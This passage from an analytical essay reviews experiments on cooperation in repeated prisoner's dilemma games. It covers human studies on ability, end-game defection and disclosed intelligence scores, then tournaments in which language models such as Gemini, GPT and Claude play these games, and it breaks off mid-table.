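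Ability had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the opening move, so the advantage of higher scorers did not come from there. This is surprising if they understood the incentives better from the start, because opening with cooperation risked little and could gain much more. Against a Grim trigger partner, cooperating throughout earned $10 and always defecting earned $3.75. Against a partner who always defected, cooperating in the first round and defecting afterwards earned $2.25, only $0.25 less than defecting from the start. A 4% chance of a Grim trigger partner was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, yet nearly half the students defected in the first round. In a 24-round public goods game at Brown University, by contrast, Putterman and colleagues found that students with higher IQs contributed more in the first round and over the first four.

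Among George Mason students in pairs where both cooperated in round one, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round two. However, there were only 51 such students, and the estimate uses only about half of them because the model had to drop cases it predicted perfectly. Over the whole game, students cooperated again 82% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, so a typical student could not improve by 28 points. A simpler model with more controls, using all 51 students, gives a more believable estimate of 11 points, but it is only weakly significant.

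### How experienced players end a game

The George Mason students played the ten-round game only once. People who play such games many times end them differently. *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986) showed this with 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld in Germany, who each played 25 games of ten rounds against changing opponents. Mutual cooperation earned each student 60 pfennigs, and mutual defection earned each 10. A student who defected against a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50.

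In every round, the students also reported what they expected of their opponent and wrote down their reasons. Selten and Stoecker could often tell from these notes when a student had intended to defect, even if the opponent defected first.

The students learned to cooperate first and only later learned when to stop. In the third game, only four of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, after the first defection, both defected until the end. In the last five games, 96% of pairs did so. As this pattern became established, the students planned to defect earlier. On average, they intended to defect first in round 9.2 in the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Selten and Stoecker counted students who never intended to defect as planning to do so in round 11. The students played in separate groups of six, and in the final game the average planned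 round was 9.0 in one group and 5.5 in another.

Embrey and colleagues call plans of this kind threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of round eight cooperates through round seven and defects from round eight onwards. If either player defects before round eight, the player following the strategy defects for the rest of the game.

### One round before the partner

An example with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why the threshold moves earlier. Suppose the partner plans to defect first in round k of a ten-round game. A player with the same plan earns 3 points in each of the first k − 1 rounds and 1 point in each of the others:

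3(k − 1) + (11 − k) = 2k + 8

A player who defects one round before the partner gives up one round of mutual cooperation but earns 5 points for the betrayal:

3(k − 2) + 5 + (11 − k) = 2k + 10

Defecting one round before the partner therefore earns 2 points more, whichever round the partner plans to defect in. If both players then switch to the earlier round, each earns 2 points less than before, and each again has a reason to defect one round earlier.

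| Both plan to defect first in | Each earns | A player who goes one round earlier earns | The partner then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No round | 30 | 32 | 27 |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 26 | 21 |
| Round 5 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Round 1 | 10 | – | – |

At each step, the best choice is to defect one round before the partner does. Someone who follows backward induction all the way and defects from round one earns only 14 points against a partner who would have cooperated until round ten, whereas waiting until round nine to defect would have earned 30. So a player who reasons well and predicts people well will cooperate for most of the game and defect shortly before the partner does.

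This makes Jones's result much less puzzling. More able players might start defecting a round or two sooner near the end, but also avoid the failures that ruin cooperation early on. Their average cooperation rate over all rounds would then be higher.

Selten and Stoecker describe the behavior of the students in Bielefeld with a simple learning rule, so the students need not have reasoned backward. A student whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A student may also plan this after both defected in the same round, but is less likely to. A student who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Students changed their plans in a direction that the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. Ability could affect how quickly people learn in this way, but Selten and Stoecker fitted the rule to each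 student without relating it to intelligence.

The shift toward earlier defection may also stop before cooperation disappears. *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The typical first defection moved to earlier rounds for several days, then settled after about a week. Roughly 40% of the players resisted the trend.

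The example above shows how such people could halt it. Suppose 40% of partners cooperate to the end with anyone who does the same, and the other 60% plan to defect first in round eight. Defecting in round seven earns 26 points with either kind of partner. Waiting until round ten earns 32 with the first kind and 23 with the second, or 26.6 on average. A selfish player would therefore wait, risking a loss of 3 points for the chance to gain 6. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, doubt about the partner's type sustains cooperation in a similar way. An able player in such a group might well cooperate longer than a less able one who had just learned to fear betrayal.

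### Why longer games begin more cooperatively

People cooperate more in longer games of known length. A common explanation is that they find it hard to reason back from the last round through many earlier ones. If so, more able players should cooperate less at the start of a long game, because this reasoning is easier for them.

Embrey and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the length of the game from the value of cooperating. Their students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or more difficult. To compare these games, the researchers calculated how likely a Grim trigger partner has to be for cooperating to earn as much as always defecting. With H rounds, this chance is

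p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

Here g is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A longer game lowers p, because a cooperative partnership produces gains over more rounds while a player who is betrayed at the start still loses only once.

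In the eight-round game with difficult payoffs, g was 2.5 and ℓ was 2.83, so p was about 0.39. In the four-round game with easy payoffs, g was 1 and ℓ was 1.42, so p was about 0.42. Cooperating required almost the same trust in both games, but backward induction took twice as many steps in the eight-round game. First-round cooperation stayed mostly between 40 and 60% in both games and did not differ significantly between them.

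The extra steps therefore don't seem to have mattered at the start. This weakens the puzzle's premise that people cooperate early in these games because they can't reason backward. The evidence is one comparison with three sessions of each game, so it could have missed a modest effect of length.

In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90% with experience, while last-round cooperation declined. Embrey and colleagues also reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. In most of them, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon became low. Inexperience may therefore partly explain why 23% of the George Mason students cooperated in the tenth round, which they played only once.

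The reanalysis also explains why Selten and Stoecker saw the first defection move earlier with experience, whereas Andreoni and Miller saw it move later. At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they learn to follow a threshold strategy, they defect less in the early rounds, so the average first defection comes later. Meanwhile, the round in which they plan to stop cooperating gradually moves earlier. Suppose a student always intends to cooperate until round five but at first follows the plan only 60% of the time. With practice, the student will seem to become more cooperative even though the plan hasn't changed.

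More able players could look more cooperative for the same reason, if they learn to follow a plan sooner. This would fit the higher scorers at George Mason, who were no more cooperative than others at the start but more often continued cooperating into round two. If so, we couldn't infer what they intended to do at the end from their greater cooperation in the middle of the game.

### A separate choice for the last round

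In a game of fixed length, it can be hard to tell whether someone who defects in round eight is planning ahead or replying to an earlier defection. Reuben and Suetens avoided this problem by ending their games at random and letting players choose separately for the case in which the current round was the last. The end effect could then appear only in that round.

When their partner had cooperated, the study's second movers cooperated in 48% of cases if the game continued and in 21%, or about six of the thirty people, if it was over. Pessimism about the partner cannot explain the fall, because the partner had cooperated in both cases. More than half of the repayment therefore depended on the game continuing. As described earlier, only about a tenth of the second movers' strategies were to cooperate unconditionally or to repay cooperation whether or not the game continued. The 21% is higher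 because a few people used other strategies, such as repaying cooperation only in the last round.

The similar drop in cooperation among first movers is much harder to interpret. They cooperated in 56% of cases if the game continued and in 19% if it was the last round. In the last round, cooperating earned a first mover 22 points if the second mover repaid and 10 if not, while mutual defection earned 15. A selfish first mover would therefore cooperate only if they expected repayment at least 42% of the time, and second movers repaid half that often. Even a first mover who cared somewhat about the partner could have defected for fear of being exploited.

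Asking players to plan for both cases does not seem to have created the end effect. Another 60 pairs made their choices in each round after learning whether it was the last. Their cooperation rates did not differ significantly from those in the main experiment, although the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Individual second movers were fairly consistent. Of those whose strategy included no cooperation in the last round, 89% chose such a strategy again in the next round, and 75% of the others again chose one that included some cooperation in the last round.

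Strategic cooperation had no clear advantage in this game. Given how first movers reacted, a second mover who always defected could expect 48.1 points, and one who repaid until the last round could expect 48.0. Comparing more and less able players in the earlier rounds would therefore reveal little about who understood the incentives. In the last round the incentives are unambiguous, because repaying lowered the second mover's score by 11 points and earned nothing in return.

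### Ability and the last choice

Selten and Stoecker, and Reuben and Suetens, explain much about how people behave in last rounds, but not whether ability affects that behavior. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured ability and tested its effect in the first round, in the second round and over the whole game, but not separately in round ten. The Castellón experiment comes as close as any of these to testing the hypothesis directly, and higher scorers there did not cooperate significantly more than others in the last round.

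In a study summarized by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, S. Duffy and J. Smith of Rutgers University had groups of four play a repeated prisoner's dilemma while remembering a number. Players remembering two digits cooperated somewhat more in the early rounds than players remembering seven, then fell faster into joint defection over the last five rounds. We would expect this if having more attention free helps players cooperate while it benefits them and stop when it doesn't. However, the evidence is weak, and a memory task occupies people's attention without changing their ability.

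A comparison of last-round cooperation between high and low scorers needs to account for earlier rounds, because the two groups may reach the last round with different histories. Suppose that 40% of high-scoring pairs and 20% of low-scoring pairs are still cooperating after round nine, and that everyone else defects in round ten. If a quarter of the high scorers in cooperating pairs cooperate again, and half of the low scorers do, the last-round cooperation rate is 10% in both groups, even though 75% of the high scorers with a cooperative partner defected, compared with 50% of the low scorers.

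A better test would compare only players whose partner had cooperated throughout, and let one player in each pair move second in round ten. It would need many more people than the experiments so far. With 167 students and a last-round cooperation rate of 23%, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 9 percentage points per standard deviation of ability. The Castellón estimate for one-shot games implies a difference of roughly that size, but the estimate is probably too high. Including only pairs still cooperating after round nine would also make the sample much smaller.

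## Playing against a partner known to be less able

A selfish player has reason to cooperate only if the partner will reward cooperation and punish defection, however many rounds remain. In most of the experiments so far, people knew nothing about their partner when they first chose. Lambrecht and colleagues (*American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, 2024) told players how they and their partner had done on an intelligence test. Students with this information cooperated less, although their games were no shorter.

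### What the players saw

Between November 2018 and October 2019, 430 students in Heidelberg and Frankfurt took a 36-problem Raven test. They then played 26 repeated games with δ = 0.75, each with a new anonymous partner. One hundred students, all in Heidelberg, played the prisoner's dilemma from the Warwick experiment, with payoffs of 50, 48, 25 and 12 points. The other 330 played two versions of the battle of the sexes.

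In *Intelligence Disclosure in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2022) kept a line from 0 to 36 on the screen during play in half the sessions, the disclosure sessions. The line showed the student's own score, the range of scores in the room and a short band containing the partner's score. The student's and partner's scores always differed by at least one point. In the other sessions, this part of the screen was blank. Before the test, the experimenters had warned students in the disclosure sessions that others would see their scores anonymously. They report that this warning had no effect on the scores.

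### Less cooperation as the gap widens

Lambrecht and colleagues focus on the first round of each game, before the partner has done anything to react to. After about ten games, students with disclosure cooperated in the first round about 15 percentage points less often than students without it. Over the whole session, the estimated reduction was 12 points.

When a student had the higher score of the pair, disclosing the scores multiplied the odds of opening with cooperation by 0.20. A student who would otherwise have opened with cooperation 95% of the time would do so 79% of the time. On average, the rate for higher scorers fell by 12.5 percentage points.

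For the lower scorer of the pair, disclosure multiplied the odds by 0.27, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. Lambrecht and colleagues conclude that disclosure clearly changed the behavior of higher scorers and call the evidence on lower scorers mixed. But the estimates for the two groups, 0.20 and 0.27, are close and imprecise. The data show that higher scorers became less cooperative, but not that they reacted more strongly than lower scorers did.

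The reduction was larger when the two scores were further apart. The regressions imply that disclosure multiplied the odds of opening with cooperation by these factors:

| Difference in score | Higher scorer | Lower scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 5 points | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 10 points | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The difference in scores already mattered in the first round of the session. Disclosure, if anything, raised cooperation between students with similar scores and lowered it once the scores were more than about five points apart. The students had no experience of one another yet, so some of their distrust must have predated the session.

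There were only three prisoner's dilemma sessions with disclosure and three without, and the standard errors treat students in the same session as independent, so the overall effect of disclosure is less certain than it looks. The effect of the gap in scores is more certain, because students in every session met partners with different scores.

Disclosure reduced earnings modestly, mainly for the lower scorers. In opening rounds they earned about 2.3 points less with disclosure, while the higher scorers earned about the same. Over all rounds, students earned 38.8 points per round with disclosure and 39.4 without it. However, the disclosure groups happened to have test scores about two points higher on average, which may have hidden part of the harm.

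### Distrust or exploitation?

The 2021 working paper by Lambrecht and colleagues describes two reasons an able player might defect against a less able one. The able player may expect the partner to defect, either by mistake or because they understand the game poorly, and want to avoid the 12 points that a betrayed cooperator gets. Or the able player may expect the partner to cooperate whatever happens, and want to earn 50 points by betraying them.

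Lambrecht and colleagues have favored different explanations. In the introduction to the working paper, they say that higher scorers were trying to earn more by not cooperating. In the 2022 slides, they ask whether that was the reason or whether higher scorers trusted their partners less, and in the final article they give the second explanation. Nobody asked the students what they expected, so the only evidence is how they played.

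Players had little to gain from exploiting a cooperative partner in this game. Defecting gains 2 points per round against a partner who never retaliates, or 8 over an average game of four rounds, but loses 67 against one who does. A selfish player would therefore defect only if they believed that at least about nine in ten cooperative partners never retaliate. In the first half of the sessions without disclosure, only an estimated 9% of lower scorers always cooperated, while 67% played Grim trigger or Tit for Tat.

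If higher scorers had nevertheless set out to exploit their partners, more of them should have defected in every round. The estimated strategies do not show this:

| Higher scorer's strategy, first half of session | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10% | 1% |
| Always defect | 13% | 14% |
| Grim trigger | 34% | 28% |
| Tit for Tat | 42% | 56% |

The shares are imprecise enough that a sizable rise in constant defection could have gone undetected. They are also hard to reconcile with the opening moves. Always cooperate, Grim trigger and Tit for Tat all begin with cooperation, so if these shares were exactly right, higher scorers would have opened with cooperation almost as often as before. The mismatch may arise because the method assumes that a higher-scoring student follows the same strategy against every lower-scoring partner. If a student cooperates with slightly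 weaker partners but defects against much weaker ones, the method counts some of those choices as errors. The estimated error rate of higher scorers did rise slightly, from 12% to 15%.

Students' reactions to a betrayal are also more consistent with distrust than with exploitation. The working paper found that, in pairs with an above-average gap in scores, disclosure made students more likely to cooperate after a round in which only one of the two had defected. A student trying to exploit the partner has no reason to do this, but one who thinks the partner makes mistakes might, because a single defection is then weak evidence of what the partner will do next.

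Without disclosure, high scorers in mixed groups had become less forgiving. Proto and colleagues mention an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues that may explain the difference. When the experimenters introduced errors into players' choices, players became more forgiving, possibly because punishment could not make the partner more careful. A student who sees that the partner has a low score may likewise treat a defection as an accident.

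The prisoner's dilemma results therefore support distrust over exploitation, though not conclusively. Lower scorers had about 80% higher odds of receiving the worst payoff, 12 points, in opening rounds, but this would happen under either explanation. Raising a betrayed cooperator's payoff from 12 points to 24 could separate the two, because a player who trusted a defector would then lose only 1 point, while the reward for exploitation would stay the same. If distrust was the reason disclosure did harm, that harm should then be small.

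### How unreliable a partner can be

Suppose the partner plays Tit for Tat but makes the opposite choice by mistake with probability e in each round. A player who always cooperates, and overlooks the mistakes, earns on average

48(1 − e) + 12e = 48 − 36e

in every round. A player who always defects earns 50 − 25e in the first round. After that the partner means to defect but sometimes cooperates by mistake, so the player earns 25 + 25e in each later round. Adding up the expected rounds and comparing the two totals shows that cooperation earns more if

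e < (25δ − 2) / (11 + 50δ)

| δ | Highest error rate at which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| Close to 1 | 38% |

A longer future makes a player more tolerant of a partner's mistakes. But if the partner makes the wrong choice more than about 38% of the time, no δ is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because the partner's later choices depend too little on what the player does now. An able player who understands how valuable a continuing relationship can be may therefore still defect if they think this partner can't sustain one.

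These results refine the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis rather than refute it, because the incentives in repeated play depend on how the partner is likely to respond as well as on how many rounds remain. The results also fit the rival explanation based on predicting partners, since the students' behavior depended on who the partner was.

But the higher scorers seem to have predicted poorly. In the first half of the disclosure sessions, lower scorers departed from their estimated strategies in about 16% of choices, less than half the 35% that would have justified defecting. Only about 17% of them always defected, and cooperating conditionally at this δ is worthwhile even if 84% of partners always defect. Students who refused to cooperate with a weaker partner were therefore probably giving up money. The working paper suggests that they learned this, because cooperation with disclosure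 had largely caught up by the second half of the session.

### When the players want different outcomes

The low-inequality version of the battle of the sexes was the Warwick game, in which coordinating earns 48 points for the player who gets their preferred outcome and 25 for the other. In the high-inequality version, the other player earns 12.

With low inequality, the higher scorer of a pair was more likely to insist on their own outcome when scores were disclosed. Disclosure raised the odds by about 32%, or 6 percentage points. Lambrecht and colleagues also compared each student's choices against weaker and stronger partners. The odds of insisting were about 42% higher against a weaker partner when scores were disclosed, but the same students behaved alike against both without disclosure. This is some of the clearest evidence in the experiment that students responded to their partner's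 score.

Many lower scorers gave way. In the first half of the session, the share who began by offering the partner's preferred outcome, or always accepted it, rose from 42% to 60%. But enough of them resisted that coordination failed more often, and the higher scorers got their preferred outcome no more often than before. The lower scorers lost about 2.2 points per round, and the higher scorers seem to have lost nearly as much.

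With high inequality, the pressure disappeared. Lower scorers got their preferred outcome more often under disclosure, with odds about 26% higher, and earned about 1.9 points more per round. Lambrecht and colleagues say that the higher scorers conceded, which fits the outcomes, but the higher scorers insisted only slightly less often than without disclosure, and the change was not significant. Part of the shift seems to have come from lower scorers refusing to give way.

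The payoffs alone do not explain why the abler players stopped insisting. In a single round with low inequality, insisting earns more than yielding if the partner has at least a 34% chance of yielding. With high inequality, that threshold falls to 20% because yielding earns so little. An able player who expected the same partner to yield just as often should therefore have insisted more. Lambrecht and colleagues think that higher scorers expected more resistance because their partners now had more to lose by yielding. The working paper offers another explanation, that the abler player let the weaker one have the larger payoff as a kind of compensation. Alaoui and colleagues, whom the final article cites, found a similar shift toward the less able player in a one-shot game, where players cannot yield in the hope of getting the larger payoff later.

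The two versions were run mostly in different cities, which weakens the comparison between them. Eight of the ten low-inequality sessions took place in Heidelberg, and six of the eight high-inequality sessions took place in Frankfurt. Disclosure did less harm to coordination under high inequality in both cities, so location probably does not explain the whole difference, but in each city the estimate for one version rests on only two sessions.

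Pressing a less able partner to yield is closer to exploitation than anything in the prisoner's dilemma results. Believing that a partner is less able can apparently make people cautious in one game and pushy in another, depending on what they expect the partner to do.

### Small differences and equal power

All the players were students, and two picked at random from the prisoner's dilemma sessions would typically differ by about six points out of 36. The effect of disclosure grew with the gap, but we can't infer from this how people would treat a partner who could not follow the game at all.

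The players also had equal power, since either could reduce the other's earnings by defecting or refusing to coordinate. The experiment could therefore test whether able players exploit someone they believe will not retaliate, but not how they treat someone who cannot. A partner who could not retaliate would change both motives. The abler player would have no reason to fear the partner, but a selfish one would also have nothing to gain from the partner's goodwill. These games cannot measure the effect of a large gap in ability combined with a gap in power, as might one day exist between AI systems and people.

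## Language models when the future shortens or ends

Researchers have also had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, play these games. An experimenter can tell a model exactly how likely another round is, and can run thousands of games cheaply. In one experiment, the chance of another round fell below the minimum at which a selfish player should cooperate. In another, the prompts identified the last round. Some models stopped cooperating and others continued, and capability does not explain the difference.

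### A 10, 25 or 75% chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six had 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. The fixed strategies included Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and random choice. Every player played every other player, and after each of five phases, the strategies that had scored well gained copies while the others lost them.

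Before every choice, the prompt included the payoffs, the history with this opponent and the chance that the match would end after the round. It also included instructions to maximize total score and to give reasoning before choosing.

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ against a Grim trigger partner is 0.5. If the chance of ending is above 50%, cooperation isn't worthwhile for a selfish player, even one who is certain that the partner plays Grim trigger. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated and what share of partners would have to play Grim trigger to make cooperation worthwhile if the rest always defected.

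| Chance of ending | δ | Grim trigger partners needed | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 20% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No share is enough | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini behaved as the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis predicts a capable player would. It cooperated most of the time when cooperation could benefit it and almost never when it couldn't. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out after two phases, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16.

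GPT-4o mini cooperated more on average as matches became more likely to end, probably because it met less defection in short matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as the model becoming more cooperative. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, most choices are opening moves, which a player makes before the opponent can have defected. In longer matches, GPT-4o mini met more defection and often retaliated, which lowered its average. A fairer comparison uses only the choices made right after both players had cooperated. In those cases, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 99.2%, 99.5% and 100% of the time as the chance of ending rose, so it hardly responded to that chance. Gemini cooperated again 99.2%, 98.1% and 0% of the time.

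The evidence at 75% is limited because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and GPT-4o mini did not last long in this one. They report that it made 194 choices, five of them defections, but that would be a cooperation rate of 97.4%. Five defections and the 95.7% cooperation rate imply about 116 choices. That total also fits the design better, since two copies playing 23 matches each in two phases, at 1.3 rounds per match, would make about 123 choices.

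Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, played only the longer games. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%. Both companies' newer models cooperated more than their older ones when cooperation could be worthwhile. The older models were never tested with a 75% chance of ending, where cooperation could not be worthwhile, so it is unknown whether the newer models also stop cooperating more readily in that case.

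The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and gave each game a 10% chance of ending after every round. Claude cooperated in 96% of its choices. After an opponent betrayed it, it cooperated 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude was forgiving in these long games, but it did not play any of the shorter ones, so we can't tell whether its forgiveness depended on expecting more rounds.

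### The reasons the models gave

The models differed in their explanations as well as their choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. At a 75% chance of the match ending, 146 of the 148 Gemini explanations on which both classifiers agreed mentioned how long the match might last. For GPT-4o mini, three out of ten did.

GPT-4o mini could draw the wrong conclusion even when it mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending. In one match it wrote that cooperating "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds if the game continues". That is true, but the game had only a 25% chance of continuing, and the model explained its choice without weighing that chance against the 2 extra points from defecting.

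In the one classified case where Gemini considered the length of the match and still cooperated, it miscalculated that length. It concluded that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average. The correct average is 1.33 rounds, and four would be correct for a 25% chance. Gemini then argued for cooperation as if the match would last four rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the reasoning produces the choice. If the model had chosen first and invented a justification afterwards, its choice would be less likely to fit a false belief about the length of the match. This is a fair argument, but a model already inclined to cooperate might also have produced a calculation that supported cooperation. A stronger test would be to replace the explanation with one that gives a different expected length and see whether the choice changes.

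Gemini's motives for defecting are also unclear, because the prompt had told it to maximize its score and defecting followed that instruction. GPT-4o mini received the same instruction and didn't follow it well, which could mean that it had a strong habit of cooperating or that it misunderstood the game. In human experiments, we can usually assume that people want the money and ask whether they also care about their partner, but here the experimenters supplied the selfish goal.

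### One-shot games and changing partners

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated an earlier human experiment with six language models. The chance of another round, δ, was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so one condition had no future interaction at all. In other games, the prompt announced a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, to match the expected lengths of the games that used δ. Three of the models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

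The people in the original experiment had cooperated as follows:

| Expected rounds | Uncertain end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, a selfish player needs a δ of at least 0.54 to cooperate with a Grim trigger partner. When δ was 0.5, just below that threshold, people still cooperated almost three times as often as in games of exactly two rounds.

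According to Zheng and colleagues, the models, like people, cooperated more when there might be another round. But the models applied rules like this more rigidly than people did and adjusted less when circumstances changed. The reasoning models could find the game-theoretic solution in games that are simple to analyse, but had trouble working out what an opponent was thinking.

In a separate set of rock-paper-scissors games, most of the models had trouble predicting even a simple program. The program repeated its move after losing and, after winning, switched to the move it had just beaten. Human players beat it by 6.4 wins on average. Five of the six models lost to it, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 20 more losses than wins. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better prediction of a partner, and better prediction is one of the rival explanations for why able people cooperate more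 in repeated games.

Zheng and colleagues also write that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 come closer than other models to the game-theoretic prediction in one-shot dilemmas, which in a prisoner's dilemma is constant defection. They cite two works from 2023 and 2024 as support, but these can't be evidence about DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025.

Repeatedly changing a player's partner also weakens the prospect of future interaction. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested this with five small, freely available models over 100 rounds. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Most of the models changed little or cooperated more with changing partners. Cooperation fell only from 93% to 88% for Google's Gemma, stayed at 100% for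 Alibaba's Qwen, and rose from 28% to 50% for Microsoft's Phi.

Qwen may have cooperated every time simply because it picked the first option. The prompt called the choices blue and yellow, always used blue for cooperation and always listed it first. Gao and Raffo also told the models to act as people with a limited ability to calculate, so their results are weak evidence of what these models do when they reason as well as they can.

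### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, avoided the labelling problem by naming the options with neutral letters and shuffling their order. He tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of these were what he calls cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round. The sample prompt in the paper does not tell the model to maximize its score.

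Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and against fixed strategies. The nine most advanced played only against fixed strategies, once in each combination of game and opponent. The table gives cooperation rates in selected rounds for seven of these nine and for GPT-5 Nano, one of the cheaper models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
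| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro fits the idea of strategic cooperation almost perfectly. It cooperated in at least 54% of games in every round before the last, then in none in the last round. Affonso compares this to the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for as long as it is useful. GPT-4.1 behaved nearly the same way, and falls outside his category of "strategic exploiters" only because he required more than 50% cooperation in round nine and GPT-4.1 had 47%.

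Three of the four larger Claude models showed little or no sudden drop in cooperation in the tenth and last round. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, although he accepts that they may not apply backward induction to such choices. But a player can see that defecting earns more in the last round by comparing that round's payoffs, without using backward induction.

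His summary that Anthropic's frontier models maintain 57% cooperation leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 61% to 32% in the last round. The newer Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 59%. With about 90 games for each model, the last-round difference between them is unlikely to be chance.

GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, which is a poor way to earn points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a Grim trigger partner until the last round and then defects earns 32 points over ten rounds, while a player who always defects earns 14. Against a partner who always defects, trying to cooperate in the first round loses only 1 point. A selfish player should therefore begin by cooperating if more than one partner in nineteen plays Grim trigger and the rest always defect. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate could come from treating every round as a separate game rather than from backward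 induction carried to round one.

### How much of the decline came from the opponents?

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 57% of last rounds. In many of the other 43%, its partner had defected earlier, so that figure overstates how often the model abandoned a cooperative partner at the end.

Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Affonso does not report this split for the last round, but his totals allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 played 72 of these games, and in an average round about 52 opponents had just cooperated and 20 had just defected. It cooperated in 41 last rounds. At its usual rate, about one of these would have followed a defection, leaving 40 that followed cooperation. Opus 4.6 would therefore have cooperated with about 77% (40 of 52) of the opponents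 who had cooperated in round nine. The true figure would be higher if more opponents than usual defected in round nine.

The same check gives a very different result for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, about 41 of its 61 opponents had cooperated in the second-to-last round, but it cooperated with none of them in the last round, so their defections can't explain its own. The two models had behaved fairly similarly over the first nine rounds, when Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation about 87% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 95%.

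Opus 4.6 may still have reacted to the approaching end. Its cooperation fell from 79% in round five to 56% in round nine, then barely changed in round ten. None of the fixed strategies it played against counts rounds, so the approaching end could not itself have made them defect more. In some games Opus 4.6 probably defected first, a few rounds before the end, as experienced human players do. If so, its cooperation did not drop in round ten partly because it had already begun defecting in those games.

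The numbers are too small to settle this. Opus 4.6 went from 40 cooperative choices in round nine to 41 in round ten. If the 72 games are treated as independent, its last-round rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 68%. The rates also combine ten games, and in at least two of them holding back can be in a player's own interest. In one, players draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. In the other, players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Separate last-round figures for the prisoner's dilemma would be more useful.

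As in many of the human experiments, both sides chose at the same time, so Gemini 3 Pro may have defected partly because it expected its opponents to. But that would mean it expected defection even from opponents who had cooperated nine times in a row. Its explanations suggest a more calculated choice. It often wrote about trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". The larger Claude models still referred to fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. Word counts are weak evidence about motives, though these are consistent with the models' choices.

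### Does capability explain the differences?

Comparisons of models from the same developer do not consistently support the idea that cooperation depends mainly on understanding the game. If it did, more capable models should cooperate more in the early rounds and stop at the end. The table shows the models' average cooperation over all rounds of the cooperation games.

| Comparison | Cooperation |
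|---|---|
| Anthropic, smaller to larger | Haiku 4.5 at 39.8%, Opus 4.6 at 71.5% |
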